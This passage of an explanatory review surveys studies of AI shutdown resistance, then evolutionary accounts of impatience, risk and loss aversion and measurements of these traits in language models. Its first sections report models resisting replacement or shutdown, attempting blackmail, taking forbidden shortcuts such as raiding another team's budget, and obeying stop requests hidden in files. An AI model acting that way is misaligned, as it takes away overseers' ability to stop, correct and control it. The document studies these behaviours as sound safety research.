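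The rate also depended on the prompt's wording. For the standard version of Qwen3-30B, it fell from 76.6 per cent to 67.9 when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system, and to 32.1 when they told the model to accept replacement. In the version trained to reason at length, the same changes reduced the rate from 33.2 per cent to 16.7 and 3.2 respectively. However, just telling this version that it was being evaluated also reduced the rate, to 19.7 per cent, so part of the effect of longer reasoning may be that it helps models recognise a test.

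A low rate does not guarantee good judgement. In a further test with real systems and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, even some with worse scores, which may explain why it was consistent.

Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure records choices, not the motives behind them. A model told "you are the existing system" may argue for that side as a lawyer argues for a client. Researchers could check this by asking a model to represent the seller of some existing accounting software, and then the seller of its replacement. If its decisions reversed as often as they did in the original experiment, the original result would reflect side-taking rather than a survival drive.

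### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

We may learn little about how models behave at work from scenarios involving blackmail or fights to the death. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven more ordinary jobs, such as submitting analyses before an operator retired the machine the model was using. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, usually against the rules. Some shortcuts involved interfering with a shutdown, and others taking money from another team's budget.

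The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time to find out what made shortcuts more common:

| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Making the approved procedure impossible to complete | +15.7 |
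| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Describing success as critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential language to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The models' behavior depended on whether a shortcut would help with the job, and dramatic language made almost no difference. In 78 of the 83 cases that the records clearly supported, the model's explanation connected the shortcut to its task, and in 74 it had tried the approved procedure first. When GPT-5.5 had too small a budget and no approved way to increase it, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

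This is good evidence that task completion drives much of the behaviour. It doesn't rule out an additional survival motive, since most of the jobs gave the model little reason to think its own existence was at stake. The 5.1 per cent figure includes budget transfers and other rule-breaking, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing programming work, then had seven models continue from the recordings. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. The study used 150 recorded tasks, six kinds of request and ten sampled positions for each, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

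The models failed to comply in 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4 per cent of tests on real developers' conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent in any of the three settings. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Rates on these tasks were mostly much higher when the models had no way to verify the request:

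| Model | Failure to stop, verifiable request (%) | Failure to stop, unverifiable request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 |

Ignoring an unverified request can be the right decision. When the researchers hid unauthorised requests to stop in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Anyone who could edit those files could therefore have halted Gemini's work. Fable 5's 23 per cent may reflect the same caution that protected it from the hidden requests.

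When models did not stop on Terminal-Bench, they most often described the request as suspicious (38.6 per cent) or put the task first (22 per cent). When Kimi K3 was told to stop in a warning about its computing budget, it took the warning as a reason to work faster. But some models continued even after confirming that a request was genuine, and on the other benchmark models gave no reason for more than half of the failures. The researchers also grouped less common reasons under "other", so their results can't rule out an occasional appeal to survival.

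If models feared termination, one would expect them to resist orders to terminate more than polite requests to stop. In the developers' conversations, a simple request to stop had the highest failure rate, 2.7 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for an overseer's order to "terminate immediately". The pattern is not consistent, though, since on Terminal-Bench the highest rate was for a scheduled shutdown.

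Using real conversations should also have made role-play less likely. Two other AI models rated these tests and genuine transcripts about equally likely to be evaluations. However, Biyani and colleagues tested only how models responded once a request arrived, so a model that persuaded its operator never to make the request would have received a perfect score.

### Why the studies disagree

The rates range from zero to 96 per cent largely because the studies measured different things. The table below compares what we can infer about motives from each study.

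| Study | Main result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlatter and colleagues | Three of 13 models resisted in 88–95% of runs | Reliable compliance by default | Task completion, confusion |
| Google DeepMind | Full compliance after clearer instructions | A strong survival drive in three models | A weak preference, or awareness of the test |
| Anthropic | Up to 86% blackmail even with an equally good successor | An assigned goal as the only cause | Role-play, distrust, hints in the instructions |
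| Masumori and Ikegami | Some models killed for energy | The idea that models need explicit orders to act this way | Role-play, chance |
| Migliarini and colleagues | 13 of 23 models above 40% bias | Impartial judgement | Taking an assigned side |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Shortcuts in 5.1% of runs, mostly when useful | Dramatic language as the main trigger | An additional survival motive |
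| Biyani and colleagues | At most 11.7% failure to stop when requests were verifiable | Widespread refusal of genuine requests | Attempts to prevent a request |

The results also come from different generations of models. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in most runs in 2025, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Better training may explain the difference, but so may the later study's much milder situations. To find out, researchers would have to run the same scenario on both models, preferably using a version that could not have been in either model's training data.

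### Is protecting the task self-preservation?

Readers disagreed about what the DeepMind study meant. One commenter argued that the models had reasoned by instrumental convergence, in which staying on helps an agent reach its goal, but had given explicit instructions even more weight. On this view, clearer instructions suppress only one effect of this reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task, and more training on long tasks could strengthen this kind of reasoning.

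Another commenter distinguished narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its assigned task. In the general kind, training has made the model try to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. This commenter thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results and no longer regarded the experiment as evidence for the general kind. The first commenter replied that the narrow kind was the whole concern, because a model that thought harder would notice that the same reasoning applied to nearly every task.

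The commenters largely agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what more capable models will do. The newer results give the first commenter's prediction little support so far, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 almost always stopped when they could verify the request to do so. But those tests involved programming tasks that users had assigned, so they provide little evidence about a model pursuing a goal of its own, which might have a stronger reason to stay on.

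Both readings differ greatly from an animal's fear of death, which doesn't depend on having an unfinished task and wouldn't ease with clearer instructions. Boudry's comparison with a chatbot that declares its undying love applies well to cases where a model pleads for its life in a story. It applies less well to a coding agent that keeps working after confirming an order to stop, because the agent really does fail to stop, whatever it feels. Fortune (2026) reports that some models act to protect other models. Imitation of people could also explain this behavior, but a drive for self-preservation alone would not.

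A stricter test for a survival drive would remove a model's other reasons to keep running. Researchers could wait until the model had finished its work, convince it that an equally good successor was ready, and give it an easy way to keep running without telling it whether to do so. For comparison, they would also test whether it took the same action to keep an unrelated program running. If the model extended its own run much more often than the other program's, neither its task nor a general reluctance to switch things off would explain the difference.

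## Are impatience, risk aversion and loss aversion products of evolution?

An agent's patience partly determines how much it would give up today to avoid being switched off tomorrow, and its attitude to risk determines whether it would gamble on not getting caught. People are often impatient and tend to be risk-averse. They also tend to be loss-averse, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Rationality alone requires none of these traits, but some of the pressures that favoured them in animals would affect other agents too.

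### A constant risk of losing the reward

Time preference is how much less an agent values an outcome because it comes later. Many explanations of it start from the risk that a delayed reward will never arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, imagine a blackbird waiting beside a bush for raspberries to ripen, which a flock of crows may eat first. If the crows have a one in ten chance of coming on any given day, fruit that will ripen tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much as ripe fruit, and fruit that will ripen in two days 0.81 times as much.

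In general, if the risk per unit of time (the hazard rate) is a known constant λ, the chance that the reward survives until time t is

s(t) = e^(−λt) = γᵗ, where γ = e^(−λ)

This is exponential discounting. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same formula. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) interpret the formula's discount factor, γ, as the probability that the agent's run continues for another step. As the hazard falls to zero, γ rises to 1 and the discounting disappears.

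An exponential discounter doesn't change its mind just because time has passed. If it can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 in seven days, and each day of waiting carries a 10 per cent risk of losing the reward, the later one is worth 0.72 and the agent takes the 1. It would still choose the smaller reward if both were 30 days further away, because the extra wait multiplies both values by the same factor. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting has this property when the discount depends only on the delay. If rationality means not undoing one's own plans, it restricts the shape of discounting but not the rate, so an agent that discounts by 50 per cent a year can be as consistent as one that doesn't discount at all.

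### When the risk is unknown

People, monkeys, rats and pigeons do not seem to discount exponentially. Fedus and colleagues give the example of a stranger who offers someone a million dollars now or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but if the choice were between a million in 365 days and 1.1 million in 366, many of the same people would wait the extra day.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this pattern can be a sensible response to not knowing the hazard. Suppose the hazard is constant, but the animal has only a spread of beliefs about it, given by p(λ) = (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). Small hazards are the most likely on this formula, and the average hazard is k. To find the chance that a reward survives until time t, we average e^(−λt) over all the possible hazards:

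∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out, because a reward that survives for a long time is probably one that faced little risk. With k at 0.1 per day, the two choices come out differently:

| Choice | Value of the 1 | Value of the 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now, or 1.5 in 7 days | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 30 days, or 1.5 in 37 days | 0.25 | 0.32 |

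The two rewards are equally attractive when the smaller one is four days away. Someone who always discounted with the same k would therefore plan to wait for the larger reward, then switch to the smaller one when it was less than four days away.

But an agent that followed Sozou's reasoning would not change its mind. If the reward is still there after 30 days, the agent has evidence that the hazard is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the expected hazard after a time τ as k / (1 + kτ), so it has dropped from 0.1 per day to 0.025. A reward of 1.5 in seven days is then worth 1.28, and the agent keeps waiting. Sozou's result can explain why someone is more patient in one choice than in another, but not why they break a resolution.

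Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection with an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they put it off. If they had been learning that the hazard was low, they should have become more determined to do it early.

### Fruit that may ripen early

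Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that animals often don't know when a reward will come. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries provide 10 units of food and normally ripen on day 2, while the blackberries provide 12 and normally ripen on day 4. Each crop has a 30 per cent chance of ripening on day 1 instead, and each day the crows have a 10 per cent chance of eating it.

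| | Value of raspberries | Value of blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| After day 1, if both crops are still there and unripe | 9.0 | 8.7 |

The bird should start at the blackberries and move to the raspberries after a day. Part of the blackberries' appeal was the chance of getting them early, and that chance has gone. The bird gains by switching and would have no reason to prevent itself, even though the switch looks like a loss of patience.

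On this account, evolution gave animals urges that suit the situations they usually face. These urges can mislead them in a laboratory, because the experimenter fixes the delays and nothing arrives early. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green, and later George Ainslie, gave pigeons repeated choices between a small early meal and a larger late one. Many pigeons chose the larger meal, then switched to the smaller one when they could. Pecking a third key at the start prevented the later switch. Few pigeons pecked it often in the early rounds, but many of those that kept switching eventually learned to use it. People do something similar when they put money into a Christmas savings account that they can't easily draw on.

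The theory fits the pigeons' behavior well. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how often food comes early for different species, which Dasgupta and Maskin leave to future work.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's idea on people. They asked 31 students at the University of Tokyo to choose between imaginary sums of money at delays from a week to 25 years, then to estimate their chance of receiving the delayed sum. The estimates fell hyperbolically, as Sozou had assumed, and students whose estimates fell faster also discounted more. But the strength of a student's dislike of this uncertainty did not significantly predict how much they discounted. The researchers concluded that distrust of the future does not fully account for impatience. The sample was too small to rule out a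 modest relationship, and the students estimated the chances after making their choices, so some may have given estimates that justified those choices.

Keramati and Gutkin give a different reason for discounting. Their model animal has to discount future rewards to take the shortest route to its set point.

### How much should an animal discount?

These theories explain the shape of discounting but not its rate, which evolutionary economists have tried to calculate from births and deaths. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) conclude that the rate equals the population's growth rate plus its death rate, provided that each animal's risks are independent of the others'. Suppose a population grows by 1 per cent a year and 2 per cent of its adults die each year. An animal that postpones having young for a year has a 2 per cent chance of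 dying first, and its young will join a population that is 1 per cent larger, so it needs about 3 per cent more young to make up for the delay.

This argument would hold even if animals never died. The population would grow faster, and an animal that delayed breeding would still fall behind its rivals.

Mortality and population growth do not obviously explain how steeply people discount the future. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates from hunter-gatherers that put annual mortality at 1 per cent for ten-year-olds, rising to 4 per cent for sixty-year-olds, while average population growth over the past two million years was close to zero. Yet some studies have found that people discount the future by 12 to 20 per cent a year.

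Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared disasters explain some of the gap. Modern hunter-gatherer populations often grow by more than 2 per cent a year. If our ancestors' populations also grew in most years and occasionally crashed, their long-run growth could have been near zero while selection favoured the steeper discounting suited to faster growth. But 2 per cent growth and 1 to 4 per cent mortality add up to an annual discount rate of only 3 to 6 per cent. Explaining the higher estimates would require severe disasters and much faster growth between them.

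Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, approached the question through inheritance. Suppose a mother can use some resources now or save them for her daughter, who will receive them on reaching the age that her mother is now. A daughter shares half her mother's genes, so the benefit to the daughter must be twice as large to be worth the same in evolutionary terms. If a generation lasts 28.9 years, as it did in Taiwan in 1906, and the population is stable, a benefit loses half its value in that time, and the discount rate is

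ln 2 / 28.9 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 per cent a year

This is close to observed long-term interest rates, but Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on the paper, show that the prediction doesn't follow. A mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday, and a mother of 30 for her daughter's thirtieth. Halving in 20 years implies a rate of about 3.5 per cent, and halving in 30 years about 2.3 per cent. A single interest rate can't make both mothers indifferent between spending and saving, so at least one of them should spend everything or save everything. Rogers also treated all children as equally likely to thrive, although a child who inherits more has better prospects.

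The models' predictions also differ on age. Rogers predicted that young adults would discount fastest over delays of five to ten years and that older children would discount only slowly. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* instead predicts that discount rates are U-shaped across life. Selection probably favours some impatience, but the theory doesn't yet predict how impatient a particular person should be.

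### Why rationality allows any attitude to risk

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent to maximise its average utility, but they let utility depend on money or food in almost any way. An agent can therefore satisfy them whether it prefers 50 units for certain or an even chance of 100 or nothing.

| Utility of an amount x | Certain 50 | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 7.1 | 5 | The certain amount |
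| x | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| x² | 2,500 | 5,000 | The gamble |

All three agents satisfy the axioms. The first is risk-averse because each extra unit is worth less to it than the last, as it is for the animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

An animal should sometimes seek risk. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. If it can have 12 for certain or an even chance of 8 or 16, it should take the certain amount. If it can have 8 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 12, it should gamble, because 8 isn't enough and the gamble gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues found this pattern in yellow-eyed juncos, which preferred a fixed number of seeds when they were getting enough food and a variable number when they weren't. Later experiments on other species have given mixed results.

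### Gambles that multiply

Another reason for caution applies when each gamble multiplies what the agent already has. Suppose an agent stakes everything on an even chance of gaining 50 per cent or losing 40 per cent. The average result is a gain of 5 per cent. Yet a win followed by a loss turns 100 into 150 and then 90, so over many rounds the agent's wealth typically shrinks by about 5 per cent a round:

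√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

After 20 rounds, the average over a very large number of players would be 265 for every 100 staked. The typical player, with ten wins and ten losses, would have 35. Only about a quarter of players would finish ahead, and a few very large winnings would pull up the average.

A more cautious player, who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each time, does better. A win adds 12.5 per cent to their wealth and a loss takes away 10 per cent. Their wealth then typically grows by about 0.6 per cent a round, the best that any fixed fraction can achieve with this gamble.

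Even so, the axioms of rational choice do not require an agent to maximise long-run growth. An agent whose utility equalled its final wealth would stake everything on every favourable bet, because the rare huge fortunes would make up for the likely ruin. In competition between lineages, though, the cautious ones would probably take over.

### Risks that a whole lineage shares

Reproduction is also multiplicative. Suppose an animal leaves an average of 1.5 successors in a good year and 0.6 in a bad one, with one generation per year and both equally likely. If each animal's luck is independent, about half of them do well every year, and a large population grows by 5 per cent a year. If they all have the same good or bad year because of the weather, the population typically shrinks by about 5 per cent a year.

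A rival kind of animal that always left exactly one successor would lose out to the animals whose luck is independent, but would outlast those that all depend on the same weather. Robson and Samuelson give a more extreme case, in which all members of a generation survive or die together and the lineage eventually dies out, however good the odds of survival in each generation.

Selection should therefore make animals neutral towards separate risks to their number of offspring, but averse to shared ones. They can still avoid a separate risk to their food, since twice the food rarely means twice the offspring. Caution about shared risks doesn't require a mind. Many desert plants produce seeds that don't all germinate in the same year, which limits the damage from a drought.

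The prediction depends partly on how the model treats time. Robson and Robalino write in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (2025) that the difference between shared and separate risk disappears if births and deaths happen continuously and do not depend on age. The difference generally returns when they do depend on age, though selection does not then always favour separate risks. They also describe experiments from 2024 in which people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even though they shared the outcome only with others in the laboratory. This result is striking because the theory is about lineages, but some people may simply dislike losing at the same time as everyone else, or enjoy doing better than their neighbours.

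### Losses and gains

Expected utility theory usually applies to final outcomes. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people instead judge gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. In one experiment, participants imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing. Of these, 84 per cent took the certain amount. Other participants imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. This time 69 per cent gambled. Both choices are between a certain 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so the description alone changed what most people chose.

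Loss aversion is a further claim about how steeply value falls on the losing side. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students that

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

A gain of 100 is then worth about 58 and a loss of 100 about −129. If we ignore the theory's separate adjustment to probabilities, someone with these values would need a possible gain of about 251 to accept an even chance of losing 100.

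Ordinary risk aversion can't easily explain such caution over small sums. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, however rich they were, would also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount at all, and hardly anyone is that cautious.

Loss aversion does not by itself break the axioms, since they allow an agent to care about changes. But if the reference point depends on how the options are described, the agent will choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently, which is much harder to defend as rational.

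### Why would losses matter more?

The risk of starvation could explain why an animal is cautious near the amount of food it needs, but not why it would be loss averse relative to whatever amount it has. If an animal has 10 units of food and needs 8 to survive the night, losing 3 will kill it, while gaining 3 will do it little good. But with 30 units, the same animal should hardly distinguish between losing 3 and failing to gain 3.

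Robson and Robalino offer a reason why the reference point might move. Brain signals are noisy, so a brain that used one fixed scale for every possible reward would have trouble telling similar rewards apart. A brain can distinguish them better if it adapts its scale to the rewards that are currently common, much as an eye adapts to dim light. This could explain why people compare outcomes with what they are used to, but not why a loss should count about twice as much as a gain.

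### Capuchins that trade for apple

If loss aversion evolved long ago, other primates might share it. M. Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos tested this in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006) by teaching capuchin monkeys to trade metal tokens for pieces of apple. In one experiment, two traders each gave one or two pieces with equal probability. One first showed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the trader who sometimes added a piece about 71 per cent of the time. In another experiment, both traders always gave one piece, but one trader first showed one piece and the other showed two. The monkeys chose the trader who showed one piece about 79 per cent of the time. The researchers inferred that loss aversion is probably innate, because the monkeys had no experience of gambling or money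 before the study.

Alan Silberberg and colleagues disputed this in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys* (2008). Removing a piece takes time, so the trader who showed two pieces also delivered the food later. The monkeys may have been avoiding the delay, in which case the experiment measured impatience instead of loss aversion. The paper's experiments with monkeys and people supported this reading.

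The Yale team later found that capuchins took more risks when a trader seemed to be removing food than when he seemed to be adding it, as people had in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. That suggests monkeys use reference points, but it doesn't show whether losses weigh more than gains. A trader who offers two pieces and delivers one is also unreliable, and the monkeys might dislike him for that reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to match the delays and let the monkeys learn in advance exactly what each trader would give them.

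### How large is loss aversion in people?

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found mostly the same patterns, though often weaker. The size of loss aversion is less certain. Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) and found that losses counted on average 1.96 times as much as gains, close to the 1992 figure. In the same year, Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed the choices from experiments with gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss, and estimated the figure at only 1.31 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 1.53).

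Part of the difference may come from how researchers design the gambles. Many experiments offer larger gains than losses, for example gains of up to 40 dollars and losses of up to 20. A loss of 20 dollars is then the largest possible loss, while a gain of 20 is only mid-sized. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart showed that when they reversed these ranges, participants gave gains more weight than losses.

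People seem to be loss-averse in many common situations, but a fixed, inherited tendency to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains is hard to reconcile with that result. An inherited tendency to compare each outcome with others in its range would fit better.

### Agents that do not age, starve or reproduce

An agent without a body could still have reason to discount, because a customer may cancel an order or an operator may end a job before the agent finishes it. If the agent knows that 2 per cent of jobs end early each day, it should multiply the value of finishing by 0.98 for each day the work will take. Sozou's calculation also applies to an agent that doesn't know the rate. But such an agent should update its estimate as the job continues, so it would have no reason to break its own plans as people do. If nothing could interrupt the job or spoil its results, the agent would not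 have this reason to discount.

The part of discounting that comes from competition between lineages would also disappear, because an agent with no descendants can't fall behind in producing them. Rogers's factor of one half would not apply to it. An agent that can invest money at 5 per cent interest should still prefer 100 now to 100 next year, however long it expects to run.

An agent can be impatient without having evolved, because a designer can make it so. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses the discount factor, γ, and sometimes lowers it to make training more stable. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its full value, even if there is no risk of losing it. Fedus and colleagues built agents that discount hyperbolically by combining estimates that use many different values of γ.

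The arithmetic of repeated gambles applies to any agent that reinvests what it has, including one that can't starve. A trading program that repeatedly stakes its whole fund on an even chance of gaining 50 per cent or losing 40 per cent will probably lose nearly all of it eventually. An agent paid a fixed fee for each separate job doesn't have this reason for caution, because one failure doesn't reduce the next fee. A pass mark can put an agent in the same position as the hungry bird. If it needs 10 points and a safe method will earn 8, it can pass only by gambling.

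AI agents can share risks without being a family. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a one in ten chance of making a certain mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 copies will fail. If every copy has the same blind spot, there may be a one in ten chance that all 1,000 fail together. The expected number of failures is 100 in both cases, but the second would be far worse for a hospital that depended on the copies. An agent that cared about keeping the hospital running would therefore have reason to avoid the second case.

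There is no comparable argument that a capable agent must give losses extra weight. An agent whose internal signals have a limited range might compare outcomes with recent ones, but that would not make losses count for more than equal gains. An agent could still acquire loss aversion if its training rewarded that trait or gave the agent human choices to imitate.

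## Do AI systems share human attitudes to delay, risk and loss?

In an agent trained purely by reinforcement learning, attitudes to delay and risk begin as settings in a formula. Language models are harder to assess because their developers don't normally set their patience or caution directly. Researchers have had to measure these traits with questions and games, many designed for people.

### Patience and caution as settings

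The discount factor, γ, determines how much value a reward loses with each step of waiting.

| γ | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent prefers one point now to two points 100 steps later, which are worth 0.73 to it now. It would wait for three points, which are worth 1.10.

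Designers often lower the discount factor γ to make learning steadier, even when later rewards matter as much as earlier ones. An agent may estimate the value of an action by adding up the rewards that follow it. Suppose each reward varies independently with a variance of 1. Over 1,000 steps the total has a variance of 1,000, so an estimate from a single run is typically off by about 32. With γ at 0.99, the later rewards hardly count, the variance falls to about 50, and the typical error is about 7. *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both use discounting for this reason. The agent then learns as if its rewards might end at any step, even when there is no such risk.

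A lower γ also helps when the agent has little data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several common learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Such penalties discourage the agent from fitting chance patterns in its data. This discounting applies to the agent's own steps, so a program that discounts later moves in a game needn't prefer 100 dollars today to 110 next year.

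The usual objective in reinforcement learning is the average total reward, which makes the agent neutral towards risk. A designer who wants a different attitude can have the agent maximise

(1/β) × ln E[e^(βR)]

where R is the total reward and β sets the attitude to risk. Consider an even chance of 0 or 110. This formula values the gamble at about 29 when β is −0.02, at 55 (its average) as β approaches zero, and at about 81 when β is 0.02. Offered a certain 50 instead, the first agent would refuse the gamble and the other two would take it. Another option is to maximise the average of only the worst tenth of outcomes, which makes this gamble worth nothing.

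A designer would also have to build in loss aversion deliberately. In ordinary reinforcement learning, falling from 3 points to −2 matters as much as falling from 8 to 3. To change that, the designer would have to pick a reference point and give extra weight to everything below it.

### How patient are language models?

Early measurements made language models look very impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years later. They asked in 22 languages and offered interest rates from 5 to 200 per cent a year. GPT-3.5's choices did not respond to the interest rate, so no discount rate could describe them. GPT-4's did, but they implied a discount rate of about 170 to 220 per cent a year. The human studies Goli and Singh used for comparison all found rates below 100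 per cent. Asking GPT-4 to reason before it chose lowered its rate to between 120 and 150 per cent.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between a smaller sum immediately and 1,000 dollars after a delay of between a month and 50 years. They first checked whether each model's choices made basic sense. Four models failed because they sometimes preferred nothing now to money later. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted delayed money more steeply than people do.

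Newer models gave very different results in *EconEvals* (2025), which tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model chose, on a user's behalf, between 100 dollars now and a larger sum one month to five years later, and explained its choice. Their choices implied annual interest rates ranging from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A person might earn roughly that much by investing the money, so the models may have been giving ordinary financial advice. If so, the rates are weak evidence of whether a model minds waiting.

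*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt), with t in days. The value of k was 0.0016 for Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.013 for the human comparison group.

These studies report patience on different scales, so the table below converts their estimates into what 100 units received in six months would be worth today.

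| Study | Models | Value to the models | Value to people in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, answering directly | 56–61 | over 70 |
| Goli and Singh | GPT-4, reasoning first | 64–67 | over 70 |
| *EconEvals* | 16 models | 94–98 | none |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Qwen3-4B | 69 | 30 |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | Claude, Gemini, Qwen3-8B | 77 | 30 |

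GPT-4 with reasoning and Qwen3-4B valued the delayed reward almost equally, but GPT-4 appeared less patient than people and Qwen3-4B far more patient, because the human figures used for comparison differed more than the two models' figures did. A claim that language models are more or less patient than people therefore means little without the sums, the delays and the human study used for comparison.

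Claude and Gemini models also looked much more patient in *EconEvals* than on the questionnaire. The model versions may have differed, and the instructions did differ, since *EconEvals* asked for reasons and the questionnaire asked for direct answers. Goli and Singh had already found that reasoning affects models' answers.

A discount rate also means little unless the model chooses to wait more often when the later reward is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did not follow this pattern, including several trained to reason. Some of the models tested were small, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. The large commercial models in *EconEvals* were mostly consistent, and newer ones tended to be more consistent.

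### Cautious, but only slightly loss-averse

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) tested nine models on choices between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. Eight were risk-averse, as people tend to be. When both options had the same average value, these eight took the gamble 11 to 38 per cent of the time. The ninth, GPT-4o mini, took it 57 per cent of the time.

The models showed much less loss aversion. Researchers measure this with λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. The estimates for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the human figures of 1.96 and 2.25 that the paper uses for comparison. However, that range includes Walasek and colleagues' human estimate of 1.31. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites an even lower human estimate, 1.07, which Yechiam and Zeif found when the gains and losses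 on offer were equally large. The models do not seem to weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, and people may not either.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the higher average payoff. Among the leading models, those trained to reason (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like this agent, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. Neither group closely matched people. The most human-like leading model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with human choices.

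Conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the question described gains or losses. Describing gains or losses affected them considerably more than it affected people. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the difference between the two groups of models, since open models with this training consistently behaved more like a payoff-maximising agent than their conversational versions did.

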